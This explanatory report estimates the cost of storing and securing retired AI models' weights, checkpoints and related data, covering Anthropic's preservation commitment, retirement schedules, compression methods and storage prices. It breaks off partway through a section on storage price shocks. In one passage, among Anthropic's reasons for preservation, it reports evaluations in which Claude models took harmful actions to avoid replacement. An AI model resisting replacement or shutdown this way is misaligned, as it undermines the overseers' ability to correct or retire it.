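# The cost and funding of keeping retired AI models secure

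## Why retired models are kept and what has been promised

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, replace them after a year or two of service. If the developer keeps an old model instead of deleting it, someone has to pay to store it and protect it against theft and loss for as long as it exists. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its old models for at least as long as the company lasts. Developers have published almost nothing about what this costs, so most figures are estimates based on assumptions or on comparisons with other digital archives.

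A developer that keeps a model mainly keeps a set of very large files containing its weights. A model learns from data through training, a long computation that adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that people often call a model's brains. The final weights are those of the finished model that the developer deployed. A developer may also want to keep the copies it saved part-way through training, the training data, the code and the logs, which together can take up far more storage. But the final weights are the most important part to keep, because training the model again would cost roughly what it cost the first time and would probably not produce the same numbers. They are also the part most worth stealing, since a thief would need only suitable hardware and some fairly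 standard software to run the model.

### Serving, storing and retiring

Storing a model takes far less hardware than serving it. To serve a model, a developer loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and keeps those machines powered, connected and ready for requests. A stored model is a copy on disk or tape that isn't running. If the model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the final weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

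Companies withdraw old models because of the cost of serving them. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". This is probably because each model needs its own machines, however few people still use it. OpenAI made a similar but milder point when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying in a statement reproduced by The Decoder that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. Storage costs also grow linearly, but each extra model adds only a few drives, whereas serving it would continuously occupy a group of processors.

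A retired model is one that its company no longer serves. Anthropic's public calendar, *Model deprecations*, lists models as active, legacy (no further updates), deprecated (still working, but with a replacement and a retirement date) or retired, at which point requests fail. OpenAI calls this last stage "shutdown". Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines it as being "completely turned off", and Google Cloud, the company's service for business customers, describes retired versions as permanently deactivated. All of these definitions concern whether a request to the old model gets an answer, and none mentions the weights. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, a preprint about auditing decisions that people make with AI, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) warn against inferring from a retirement schedule that the weights will be destroyed.

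A retired model is one that its developer no longer offers for general use, whether or not the weights still exist. This definition has borderline cases. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in February 2026 without changing access through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 that month, but Google Cloud, which resells Claude models, set a later date. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown, and Anthropic still lets paying subscribers use Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired in January 2026. Most retired models are not kept available in these ways. If the developer keeps them at all, they go into a dormant archive, a store of material that the owner protects but rarely or never uses.

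### Anthropic's commitment of November 2025

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". It said it would keep them "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it, and to keeping the transcripts and Anthropic's analysis with the weights. The company called preserving the weights "a small and low-cost first step" and said it wanted to avoid closing any doors irreversibly and to be able to bring past models back.

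On the most natural reading, the promise covers every public Claude model, including the twelve that Anthropic had already retired by that date, but covers internal models only from November 2025. Anthropic does not define "significant" internal use, and it does not mention copies from part-way through training or the data and code around the model. It also does not state how many copies it will hold or how well it will guard them. The obligation may end with the company, and the archive would then need somebody else to pay for it. "Low-cost" is easy to believe for storing two terabytes on a drive, but hard to assess for decades of guarding, because the commitment does not describe the guarding.

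Anthropic gives four reasons for making retirement less final. The first is safety. In alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it turned to worse ones when testers left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will give models less reason to act this way. Second, some users find a particular model useful or compelling even after better ones exist. Third, researchers still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Fourth, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

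Ku and Siddiqui's work suggests that accountability is another reason to keep retired models. If a bank or an agency used a model to help decide a case, a later reviewer may want to know what the same model would have decided had the facts been slightly different, and this cannot be determined from records alone. Ku and Siddiqui compared answers to 50 approve-or-decline cases from Llama 3.3 70B and from GPT-OSS 120B, a replacement that the hosting company Groq recommends for it. The models' usual decisions differed in 19 cases. That figure should be read with caution because the results were paired after the fact and the two models had run with different length limits and reasoning settings. It is still evidence against assuming that a reviewer can put the same question to the newer model and get the old one's answer.

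The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specified documentation for ten years (Article 18) and automatic logs under their control for at least six months (Article 19). Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither article requires the provider to keep the exact model in working order. A developer could therefore comply with both without keeping the model's weights.

### What other developers have said

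OpenAI appears to have made no formal promise of this kind. The closest it has come is a farewell that its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted when the company withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025. In the post, quoted by LatestLY, he said he would "keep your weights on a special hard drive to give to some historians". This suggests that OpenAI meant to keep GPT-4 at the time, but the remark concerns only one model, sets no period and isn't binding. OpenAI's deprecation page covers notice periods and replacements in detail, but not what happens to weights afterwards. At least one customer, Lify, has asked the company to publish a clear policy on this, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

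It is unknown whether Google, xAI and Meta keep the weights of their retired models. Google's deprecation page covers dates and endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests), so the lack of any mention of weights there is weak evidence about what the company stores. The notice in xAI's *Migration Guides* that eight Grok models would retire on 15 May 2026 covers where requests would go next. Meta's position differs in part because it has released the weights of many of its Llama models for anyone to download. Outsiders can keep copies of those whatever Meta decides, and there is little left to keep secret.

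None of the existing statements includes a budget. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* contains a figure, and Altman's post mentions a hard drive but not a cost.

### How fast the inventory grows

The best available measure of how long models stay on sale is a list of 22 retirements at three providers, which Siddiqui compiled and Ku rechecked. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months and the mean was almost 19, with a range from 4 to 40 months. Of the 22 models, 17 lasted less than two years. Ku and Siddiqui describe the list as a sample that may not include every retirement. They also caution that the release dates may not match the day customers of a given service could first use the model.

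The developers' retirement schedules for the following months fit that picture fairly well. The table shows the main language models due to retire between the end of November 2026 and April 2027, according to Anthropic's and OpenAI's mid-November listings. Google's date comes from TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators that compiled the three companies' schedules on 13 November. Each model's age is calculated from its published release date, including the dates endoflife.date gives for o3 and GPT-4.1, or from the date in the model's name.

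| Date | Developer | Models | Approximate age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months |
| 1 December 2026 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 17 months |
| 11 December 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5 (four variants), o3, o3-pro | 16 months for GPT-5, 20 for o3 |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions | 21 months for GPT-4.1, 26 to 30 for the GPT-4o models |
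| 1 April 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 nano | 17 months for GPT-5.1, 12 for GPT-5.4 nano |

Such shutdown dates can change. In June Google gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September it said the 2.5 models were not deprecated. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro and Flash and announced that it would send their requests to newer models from 1 December, according to a notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Some recent models have had much shorter lives than the census median. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and was redirecting its requests to a successor by 8 October, eight weeks later.

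The number of retirements also doesn't exactly match the number of sets of weights. OpenAI's page has 34 model entries due for shutdown between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027, many of them for speech or images. One entry covers two dated versions of the same speech model. GPT-5 and GPT-5 pro have separate entries but may share weights, since the recommended replacement for GPT-5 pro is an ordinary model with a "pro" setting switched on. Customers' fine-tuned versions (copies that OpenAI has trained further on a customer's data) have no entries of their own, although they retire together with the model they are based on.

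Anthropic's list is easier to use. By mid-November 2026 it showed 19 retired models: seven from 2024, five from 2025 and seven from 2026. That is a little over six a year, not counting any internal models that the 2025 commitment covers, which a public list leaves out. Over the long run, the rate depends on how many models the developer releases each year. How long each model stays in use affects when it enters the archive but has little effect on the rate. A developer that retires six models a year and deletes none will hold sixty after a decade, and will keep paying for all of them even if it releases no more.

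Those sixty models may never bring in revenue again. A developer making such a promise would first have to know how much it costs to store and guard them. It would also have to settle who will pay, perhaps even after the company itself has gone. And it would have to consider whether the protection would still be there in the thirtieth year, when the people who made the promise have left and the archive is just another budget item.

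## How much data a growing inventory contains

The amount of data in an archive of sixty retired models depends mostly on what the developer keeps besides the final weights, which are the smallest part. Checkpoints, the copies saved part-way through training, usually take up much more space. The archive may also hold supporting artifacts, which are everything else someone would need to run, study or reconstruct a model, such as code, configuration, training data, logs, evaluations, transcripts and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units (tokens) that a model reads. No developer has published the size of such an archive, but it can be estimated, with a few assumptions, from the sizes researchers have published for single models and checkpoints.

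### Final weights

The 2 TB figure for a trillion-parameter model is based on the common practice of storing each weight as a 16-bit number, or two bytes. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the training of a family of open models with 2 to 120 billion parameters, and the file sizes of the first three matched two bytes per parameter to within 0.004%. File headers probably explain the difference.

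Some models have reached a trillion parameters. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 at 405 billion parameters, or 810 GB of weights, and a model called Step-2 at one trillion. *Trillion Parameter AI Serving Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* (Hudson, Pauloski and colleagues, 2023) lists Huawei's PanGu-Σ as another trillion-parameter model and includes GPT-4 based only on a rumour. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely disclose how large those models are. Some very large models use only part of their network for each token, which makes them cheaper to run, but an archive still has to store the whole network.

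Storing weights at lower precision shrinks the files in proportion. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB with 8-bit weights and 0.5 TB with 4-bit weights.

### Why a resumable checkpoint is seven times larger

A developer that wants to continue training from a checkpoint needs more than the weights. At each step of training, the algorithm works out a gradient *g* for every parameter, which indicates how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error. Adam, the most common training algorithm for language models, doesn't apply the gradient directly. It keeps two running statistics for each parameter, with these typical settings:

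*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

It then changes the parameter by an amount roughly proportional to *m*/√*v*. These two statistics are the optimizer state, and at 32 bits each they take eight bytes per parameter. Training also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which takes another four bytes, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. With the two-byte weights, the total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion parameters. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same per-parameter figure for a full training snapshot.

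A figure of 16 bytes is also common. It goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same sum. The extra two bytes are for the gradients, which occupy memory during training. A checkpoint can omit them because the algorithm recomputes them at each step.

One example is BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, each full checkpoint took 2.3 TB, seven times the 329 GB of the 16-bit weights alone. BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, a published checkpoint from which training can resume, is 2.51 TB, or 14.3 bytes per parameter. The two checkpoint sizes probably differ only because one is in binary units and the other in decimal units.

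A checkpoint shrinks to 10 bytes per parameter if the optimizer's statistics are stored in 16 bits each, and to 8 bytes if they are stored in 8 bits. *Memory Efficient Mixed-Precision Optimizers* (2023) mentions alternatives to Adam that keep four or two bytes of state per parameter instead of eight, which gives the same totals. With 32-bit statistics, a developer could still reduce the checkpoint to 12 bytes per parameter by leaving out the 16-bit weights, which it can normally recreate by rounding the 32-bit copy. Lowering only the deployed model's precision makes the checkpoint larger relative to the final weights. If those weights take one byte each and nothing else changes, the checkpoint is 13 times as large.

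### Three retention policies

The example developer is an invented company that retires six one-trillion-parameter models a year for ten years, close to the rate at which Anthropic has been retiring public models. Its sixty sets of final weights take up 120 TB. If it also keeps 100 resumable checkpoints from each training run, each seven times the size of the final weights, the archive grows to 84,000 TB, or 84 petabytes (PB), which is 700 times as much. The model-sharing site Hugging Face held just over 76 PB of models and datasets at the end of 2025, according to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and its total doubled in the following five months.

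The assumption of 100 checkpoints is realistic. Srinivasan Ashok (2026) notes in *ULPack* that the research projects Pythia and OLMo, which release their models together with the training history, each publish tens to hundreds of checkpoints, and calculates that saving BLOOM's weights every 1,000 steps of its 93,000-step training run would take roughly 30 TiB, or 33 TB. Those 93 copies would take about 230 TB if each also included the data needed to resume training.

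Developers write many more checkpoints than this during training, mainly to protect against hardware failure. Han and colleagues report that 419 of the 466 interruptions in a 54-day period of Llama 3's training were unexpected failures. Peng and colleagues give the usual interval between checkpoints as a few hundred steps, which would produce several hundred copies in a run of BLOOM's length. Most are no longer needed once the run has moved on, but Lan and colleagues cite reports that some production teams may keep all of them to trace what happened. Keeping everything could therefore mean storing well over 84 PB.

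A developer can store an amount between the two extremes by keeping fewer checkpoints, dropping the optimizer state, or both. The table gives totals for a single copy of the archive, so a second copy in another building would double them. The last checkpoint in each series is assumed to contain the final weights.

| What the developer keeps for each model | Size per model | After ten years | Multiple of final weights |
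|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | 2 TB | 120 TB | 1 |
| One resumable checkpoint, from the end of training | 14 TB | 840 TB | 7 |
| Ten checkpoints, weights only | 20 TB | 1.2 PB | 10 |
| Ten resumable checkpoints | 140 TB | 8.4 PB | 70 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | 12 PB | 100 |
| 100 resumable checkpoints | 1,400 TB | 84 PB | 700 |

Which of these to keep depends on the archive's purpose. The final weights are enough to run a retired model again, interview it or compare it with a newer one. Researchers who want to know when an ability appeared during training need earlier copies too, but usually only the weights. Resuming training exactly where it stopped also requires the optimizer state. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training restarts. The damage is probably temporary in most cases, because at the settings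 above *v* mainly reflects the last thousand or so steps and a restarted run would gradually rebuild it, but the resumed run would still differ from the original.

A weights-only series with one resumable checkpoint at the end therefore looks like a sensible compromise. With ten copies per model, it would take 32 TB for each model and just over 1.9 PB for the whole inventory after ten years. The developer could space the copies more closely in early training, when the weights change most, and also keep any checkpoint from which it later grew another model. In the family that *Reversible Foundations* describes, the 5-billion-parameter model started from the final checkpoint of the 2-billion one, and the 9-billion model from that of the 5-billion one. The released 120-billion model came from a routine checkpoint at step 5,161, although training continued to step 5,184. In a case like this,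 a developer that deleted its routine checkpoints without reviewing them could delete the weights it had released.

### What compression can save

Successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so a developer can store the first in full and only the changes after that. ULPack does this without losing any information, storing how much each weight has changed since the previous checkpoint. It compresses these differences by using the size of a weight to predict roughly how far it will have moved. On late BLOOM checkpoints a thousand steps apart, the compressed files were 33% of the original size. At intervals of 5,000 and 10,000 steps, measured across all of training, they were 53% and 57%. Results for three other models ranged from 42% to 79%. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) describes a similar method that reduced checkpoints from late in the training of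 the open model Amber to 38% of their original size.

These results suggest that the example developer could shrink its 12 PB of weights-only checkpoints to between 4 and 7 PB. The lower end is optimistic, because the 33% figure covers only the last 3% of BLOOM's training, when the weights were barely changing. Thinning also makes this kind of compression less effective, because copies that are further apart differ more. Better software can help only so much, because the last few bits of each weight are close to random. For a long-lived archive, a bigger drawback may be that each copy depends on the previous one. To restore the fiftieth checkpoint, the developer has to decode the forty-nine before it, and damage to one could make all the later ones unreadable. Storing a full copy every so often limits the harm but saves less space.

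Compressing the 16-bit weights in resumable checkpoints saves very little, because they take up only two of every 14 bytes. Cutting them to 57% of their size would reduce the total from 84 PB to about 79 PB. Leaving them out and recreating them by rounding would reduce it to 72 PB. Srinivasan Ashok did not test ULPack on optimizer state, which makes up most of the data.

Most methods for compressing the optimizer state lose some information. Adam is sensitive to this because it divides by the square root of *v*, so when *v* is small, a small error in it can change the next update a lot. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ordinary 8-bit compression on a million parameters of a small language model. For 2,469 of them, the next update changed by more than 1% of the learning rate, the basic step size in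 training. The paper's own method compresses a parameter's statistics only if the next update stays within that 1% for any gradient in a set range, and stores the others exactly. This cut the optimizer state by about 70% in 120 test restorations. The same saving would reduce the example developer's data from 84 PB to about 50 PB. But Zhang and colleagues tested only two models, the larger with 125 million parameters, and their guarantee covers only the first update after restoring.

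Kim and Belyaev (2025), in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*, report a much larger saving, with a compression ratio of around 90 on a model with 410 million parameters. If the same ratio held at the example developer's scale, it would reduce 84 PB to less than 1 PB. Before compressing, their method uses an earlier technique called ExCP to discard small values and round the rest to a few levels. They relied on ExCP's published results for the quality of the restored models. Peng and colleagues warn that, with ExCP, a model's error can jump when training resumes and take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. Such an archive holds an approximation of the checkpoint, which may be enough for some research but not for an exact record.

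Peng and colleagues report sixteenfold compression for weights, but an archive would not achieve this. Their method records one bit per weight to show whether it has changed, plus two bytes for each weight that has. An uncompressed weight takes 16 bits, so the method can compress weights at most sixteenfold, and only when none have changed. It was designed for checkpoints taken a few steps apart, whereas almost every weight may have changed after a thousand steps.

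Compressing models together saves more space when the models are closely related. Lan and colleagues compared each part of a model with the most similar part of any other, and reduced the storage needed for 2,890 Hugging Face models by 70.5%. But fine-tuned versions of other people's models make up 99.1% of the model storage on that site. A developer that keeps many variants of one base model could also expect a large reduction. A developer whose sixty models came from separate training runs would probably save much less space, but with 120 TB to store, it would have little need for compression.

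### Training data, conversations and running states

Code, tokenizer and configuration files, and transcripts of Anthropic's interviews with models before retirement are all negligible in size beside the weights, but training data can be large. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 60 TB of text at an assumed four bytes per token. That is half the size of the final weights of all sixty models in the example. Successive models probably share much of their data, so the developer could store the shared data only once. Sixty separate sets would take 3.6 PB, and images or video would add far more.

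How much of this data is worth keeping depends partly on whether only the model matters. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that developers should preserve enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, in case future people want to revive them and improve their existence. They are concerned with each running instance as well as the model, and would prefer developers to store the full state of every instance when it ends. Where that is not feasible, they think developers should keep enough to re-derive the state exactly, such as the model, training data, random seeds and user inputs. Failing that, developers should keep as much as possible, so that someone could produce a very close replica. Bostrom and Shulman think saving the state at every time step would be ideal but probably too expensive, and tentatively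 suggest spending about 0.1% of the cost of running the AI on storage.

For a chatbot, the first two options differ vastly in volume. During a conversation, a language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. Suppose that the example developer's models handle 100 million conversations a day, each with 5,000 tokens, and that the cache takes 100 kB per token. Each conversation then ends with half a gigabyte of cache, and saving all of them would take 50 PB a day. The text of the same conversations, at four bytes per token, would take only 2 TB a day. A later researcher with the final weights and the original software could recompute the cache from the text, although small differences between computers might prevent an exact match. The transcript already contains the model's replies, so the researcher would not have to reproduce the random choices behind them.

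A 2025 proposal called for roughly this: keeping every conversation, or as many as possible, with a pointer to the model that took part. It responded to Anthropic's commitment by arguing that preserving weights is not enough, because if models have experiences at all, these may belong to particular conversations. It also argued that keeping conversations is practical, since text takes little space and companies already store most chats by default. A single conversation takes only 20 kB, but under the assumptions above, ten years of them come to 7.3 PB. That is about 60 times as much as the final weights, though less than a tenth of the full set of checkpoints. Storage may not be the main obstacle, because some users delete their chats and expect them to stay deleted, and business customers may not allow the developer to keep theirs.

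Bostrom and Shulman's third option, saving enough data to make a close replica, would cost the least. The final weights without any conversations might be enough to replicate the model, though hardly each instance. Storing heavily compressed checkpoints would also fall under this option.

### If models keep getting larger

All the totals so far are for models with a trillion parameters each. If model size grows by a fraction *g* each year, the final weights after ten years take up 12 TB × ((1 + *g*)¹⁰ − 1)/*g*. The total for checkpoints grows in the same proportion.

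| Yearly growth in model size | Parameters in the tenth year | Final weights after ten years | 100 resumable checkpoints per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 trillion | 120 TB | 84 PB |
| 25% | 7.5 trillion | 400 TB | 280 PB |
| 50% | 38 trillion | 1.4 PB | 950 PB |
| 100% | 512 trillion | 12 PB | 8,600 PB |

Past growth doesn't help much in choosing a row. In Peng and colleagues' list, the largest model from 2019 has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for 2020, 540 billion for 2022 and only 405 billion for 2024. Model sizes seem unlikely to double every year for a decade, given the cost of running the resulting 512-trillion-parameter model.

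Growth also means that newer models take up a larger share of the space. At 50% growth a year, the thirty models from the first five years account for only 12% of the data, so a developer that deleted them all would lose half its collection and save little storage. Keeping fewer checkpoints for the newest models would save far more. Even with 50% growth, ten years of final weights take up less than 2% of the space that the full set of checkpoints would need with no growth.

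## What it costs to store the data for decades

At current archive prices, three copies of the final weights of all sixty models in the example cost about $4,300 a year to store, and three copies of the full 84 PB of checkpoints cost about $3 million. Both figures assume $12 per terabyte (TB) a year for each copy, which is close to what the largest cloud companies charge for data that customers rarely read. The price in twenty or thirty years is much less certain. Storage prices fell very quickly for about three decades and then more slowly, and disk prices rose in 2025 and 2026.

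### The parts of a storage bill

The owner of an archive has to buy media, usually disks or magnetic tapes, and provide space and power for them, although tapes on a shelf use no power. With disks, the media cost far more than the electricity. Three copies of 84 PB would fill 8,400 disks of 30 TB each. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) puts the average price of disk capacity in 2025 at about $15 per TB. At that price the disks would cost about $3.8 million, or $950,000 a year if the developer replaced them every four years. If each disk draws 8 watts and electricity costs 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power comes to about $65,000 a year before cooling.

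According to *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012), operators often replace disks long before they wear out, once newer disks hold so much more that the old ones no longer justify their space and power. In one of the paper's simulations, of an archive growing by 57% a year, the cheapest policy was to replace disks after less than three years. An archive that has stopped growing can probably wait longer, especially if new disks are only slightly better. Tapes become a problem when new drives can no longer read them. Drives for LTO-10, the latest generation of the most common tape format, cannot read LTO-8 cartridges or anything older, according to MagStor's *LTO-10 Media Now Shipping From Fujifilm and Sony in Two Capacities* (2026). The owner therefore has to copy the data onto newer tapes every few generations or keep old drives working.

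Data can also decay without anyone noticing. To check for damage, an archive reads each file, computes a short fingerprint from it and compares this with the fingerprint it recorded at the start. This is cheap on the owner's own disks but expensive in a cloud archive, which charges for reading. At AWS's lowest retrieval rate, $2.50 per TB, a monthly check would cost $30 per TB a year, two and a half times as much as the storage. A yearly check would add about a fifth to the storage bill. *Economic Models Of Long-Term Storage* (2019), a blog post by David Rosenthal, the first author of the 2012 paper, describes how Stanford University's digital repository avoids these charges. It keeps copies with three cloud companies but checks only its own local copy, which it does very often. Stanford is relying on the same file not going bad in all three clouds at once, and at the time of the post it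 had never needed the cloud copies for a repair.

### Current prices

Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, or $11.88 per TB a year, for Deep Archive, its cheapest storage, according to its *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. Customers wait 12 to 48 hours to get their data back, which hardly matters for a retired model. Google's equivalent costs $0.0012 per gigabyte a month in Iowa, or $14.40 per TB a year, according to a 2024 copy of Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. nOps' *Google Cloud Storage Pricing 2026* lists the same rate. Qualstar, which sells tape systems and so has an interest in the comparison, puts tape at $7 to $15 per TB a year with all running costs included, and disk at $60 to $150. Backblaze, a smaller cloud company, charges $6.95 per TB a month, or $83.40 a year, for data that customers can read at any time.

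| Type of storage | Cost per TB a year |
|---|---|
| AWS Deep Archive | $11.88 |
| Google Archive, Iowa | $14.40 |
| Tape, with running costs (Qualstar) | $7–15 |
| Backblaze, readable at any time | $83.40 |
| Disk, with running costs (Qualstar) | $60–150 |

The $12 assumption is therefore about right for cold storage. AWS stores each purchased copy across several sites in a region, so the weights would survive the loss of a whole building even if a developer bought only one copy. Buying three still makes sense, preferably from different companies, because AWS's redundancy does not help if an employee deletes the archive by mistake or the account lapses. A developer willing to risk buying only one copy could store the final weights for about $1,400 a year, or the full set of checkpoints for about $1 million a year.

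Tape media alone are cheaper than the table suggests. Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work for IBM's tape business, give a 2025 price of about $2 per TB, but this uses the tape industry's assumption that data will compress by a factor of 2.5. Weights compress much less, so about $5 per TB is more realistic. The newest cartridges hold 30 TB and cost $275 to $315 each, according to TechRadar's *Tape storage is not dead yet*, or around $10 per TB. Four cartridges would hold the final weights of all sixty models, and a copy of the 84 PB would need 2,800. For the small archive, the tapes would cost little compared with a drive and someone to run it, so the cloud is probably cheaper. For the large archive, an in-house tape library might save money.

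The next table applies these prices to four of the retention policies, once all sixty models are in the archive.

| What the developer keeps | Size of one copy | Three copies at $12 per TB | Three copies at Backblaze's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | 120 TB | $4,300 a year | $30,000 a year |
| Ten weights-only checkpoints and one resumable one per model | 1.9 PB | $69,000 a year | $480,000 a year |
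| 100 weights-only checkpoints per model | 12 PB | $430,000 a year | $3 million a year |
| 100 resumable checkpoints per model | 84 PB | $3 million a year | $21 million a year |

The bill starts at a tenth of these amounts and grows as the developer retires more models. If prices never changed and the developer retired no more models after the tenth year, thirty years of storage at $12 would cost about $110,000 for the final weights and $77 million for the full set of checkpoints.

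Stanford's costs are a useful check on the example because they come from a spreadsheet that a real archive used for planning. One local copy and three cloud copies together cost $317 per TB a year at first, falling to $196 over eight years. That is several times the $36 for three cold copies in the example, mainly because Stanford keeps a local copy on disk that people can use. At Stanford's rates, storing the sixty sets of final weights would cost between $24,000 and $38,000 a year, which is still very little for a company that trains trillion-parameter models.

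### The estimate of under $100 a year

*Model weight preservation*, a 2026 essay on whether keeping weights would benefit AI systems, includes one of the few published estimates of the storage cost for a particular model. Its author asked three chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, what it would cost to store one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights. All three estimates were less than $100 a year.

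The agreement of three chatbots is weak evidence, because they probably learned from much the same text and none is likely to have data on the model's size. But list prices support their estimate. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, which costs $24 a year to store in a cloud archive, or $72 for three copies. A single copy would cost less than $100 a year for any model of up to about four trillion parameters. The estimate is too low if the developer wants the weights readable at any time, since storing 2 TB that way costs $167 a year at Backblaze's price.

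The chatbots also estimated that keeping all the hardware that had run the model would cost six to eight orders of magnitude more. The essay considers this option because, if AI systems can have interests, those interests might belong to the particular machines running a model rather than to its weights. In that case, storing one copy of the weights would do little to serve those interests.

The gap is so large because a popular model runs on many processors at once. Suppose it uses 50,000, each costing $30,000 and drawing a kilowatt, including cooling. Keeping them switched on, so that the weights stay in memory, would take about $48 million of electricity a year, two million times the cost of storing one copy. The developer would also need new processors for its next model. Replacing all 50,000 would cost $1.5 billion, or $300 million a year over five years, which brings the ratio to about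 15 million. The chatbots left out such opportunity costs, so their upper figure of eight orders of magnitude seems high unless the fleet is much larger.

### How fast storage has become cheaper

The Kryder rate is the yearly percentage increase in the storage capacity that a given sum buys. It comes from Kryder's law, the observation that the number of bits on a given area of disk doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. Getting 41% more capacity for the same money means paying 29% less per byte, which is one reason why sources describe the same history as a fall of 30% or of 40% a year. Storage costs fell so fast for about thirty years that archives could almost ignore the cost of storing data in the distant future. If costs fall by 30% a year, storing a file after ten years costs less than 3% of what it did at the start.

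Rosenthal and colleagues argued in 2012 that the rapid fall in disk prices was ending. The disk industry had already cut its forecast of density growth from 40% a year to 20%, and they thought even 20% might be optimistic. The industry's next technology, which heats the disk with a laser to write smaller bits, had been due by early 2010 but was proving much harder to build than expected. Bits were also approaching the size at which heat alone can flip them. Mergers had left two companies, Western Digital and Seagate, with more than 85% of the market and less reason to compete on price. People were also moving from desktop computers to laptops and tablets, which reduced sales of the large, cheap disks that archives used.

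The prediction has held up well. Lauhoff and Shahidi found that between 2012 and 2025 the price per TB fell by 13% a year for disk, 14% for tape and 17% for flash memory, the chips in solid-state drives. Over thirteen years, a 13% annual fall cuts the price to about a sixth, whereas a 30% fall would have cut it to a hundredth. Disk density rose by only 8.5% a year. The 13% figure may slightly overstate the underlying trend for disks, because prices in 2012 were unusually high. Laser-heated recording has also been slow to spread. Western Digital does not plan to ship drives that use it in volume until the first half of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman’s Upside Call*, although Seagate already sells them to the big cloud companies.

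### Why cloud prices do not follow disk prices

A developer that rents storage pays the cloud company's price, which doesn't necessarily fall when disks get cheaper. Rosenthal and colleagues looked at four services launched between 2006 and 2011 and found that their basic prices had fallen by at most 3% a year, while disk prices had historically fallen by at least 30% a year. Amazon's basic price fell from 15 to 12.5 cents per gigabyte per month in six years. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, since its price for the largest customers had fallen by about 10% a year.

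Their explanation was that customers found it expensive to leave. Transferring 135 TB, slightly more than the final weights in the example, out of Amazon's storage would have cost $10,750, more than a month's storage fees. A competitor would have had to charge far less to make switching worthwhile, and Amazon could always have undercut it.

The 3% figure did not last. By 2019 a customer of Stanford's size was paying Amazon 2.1 cents, so prices must have fallen steeply in between. Prices seem to stay flat for long stretches and then move in steps. AWS launched Deep Archive in 2019 at $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, according to StorageNewsletter's *AWS S3 Glacier Deep Archive Storage Class for Secure, Durable Object Storage* (2019). It charged the same in 2026, which after inflation was a fall of a few per cent a year. Prices can also rise. Google raised the price of one kind of storage for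 rarely used data by half, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* updates for 2022 and 2023.

Renting also requires continuous payment. Rosenthal and colleagues warned that even a temporary shortage of money can lead to permanent loss, because the service may delete data when the customer stops paying. A tape left on a shelf can keep its data for a few years without further payment.

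### The price shocks of 2011 and 2025–26

Floods in Thailand in 2011 destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity for making disk drives, and prices doubled almost immediately. In 2012 they were still about 60% above their pre-flood level. Rosenthal and colleagues attributed this partly to the cost of rebuilding and partly to the two main manufacturers using the opportunity to raise their profit margins.

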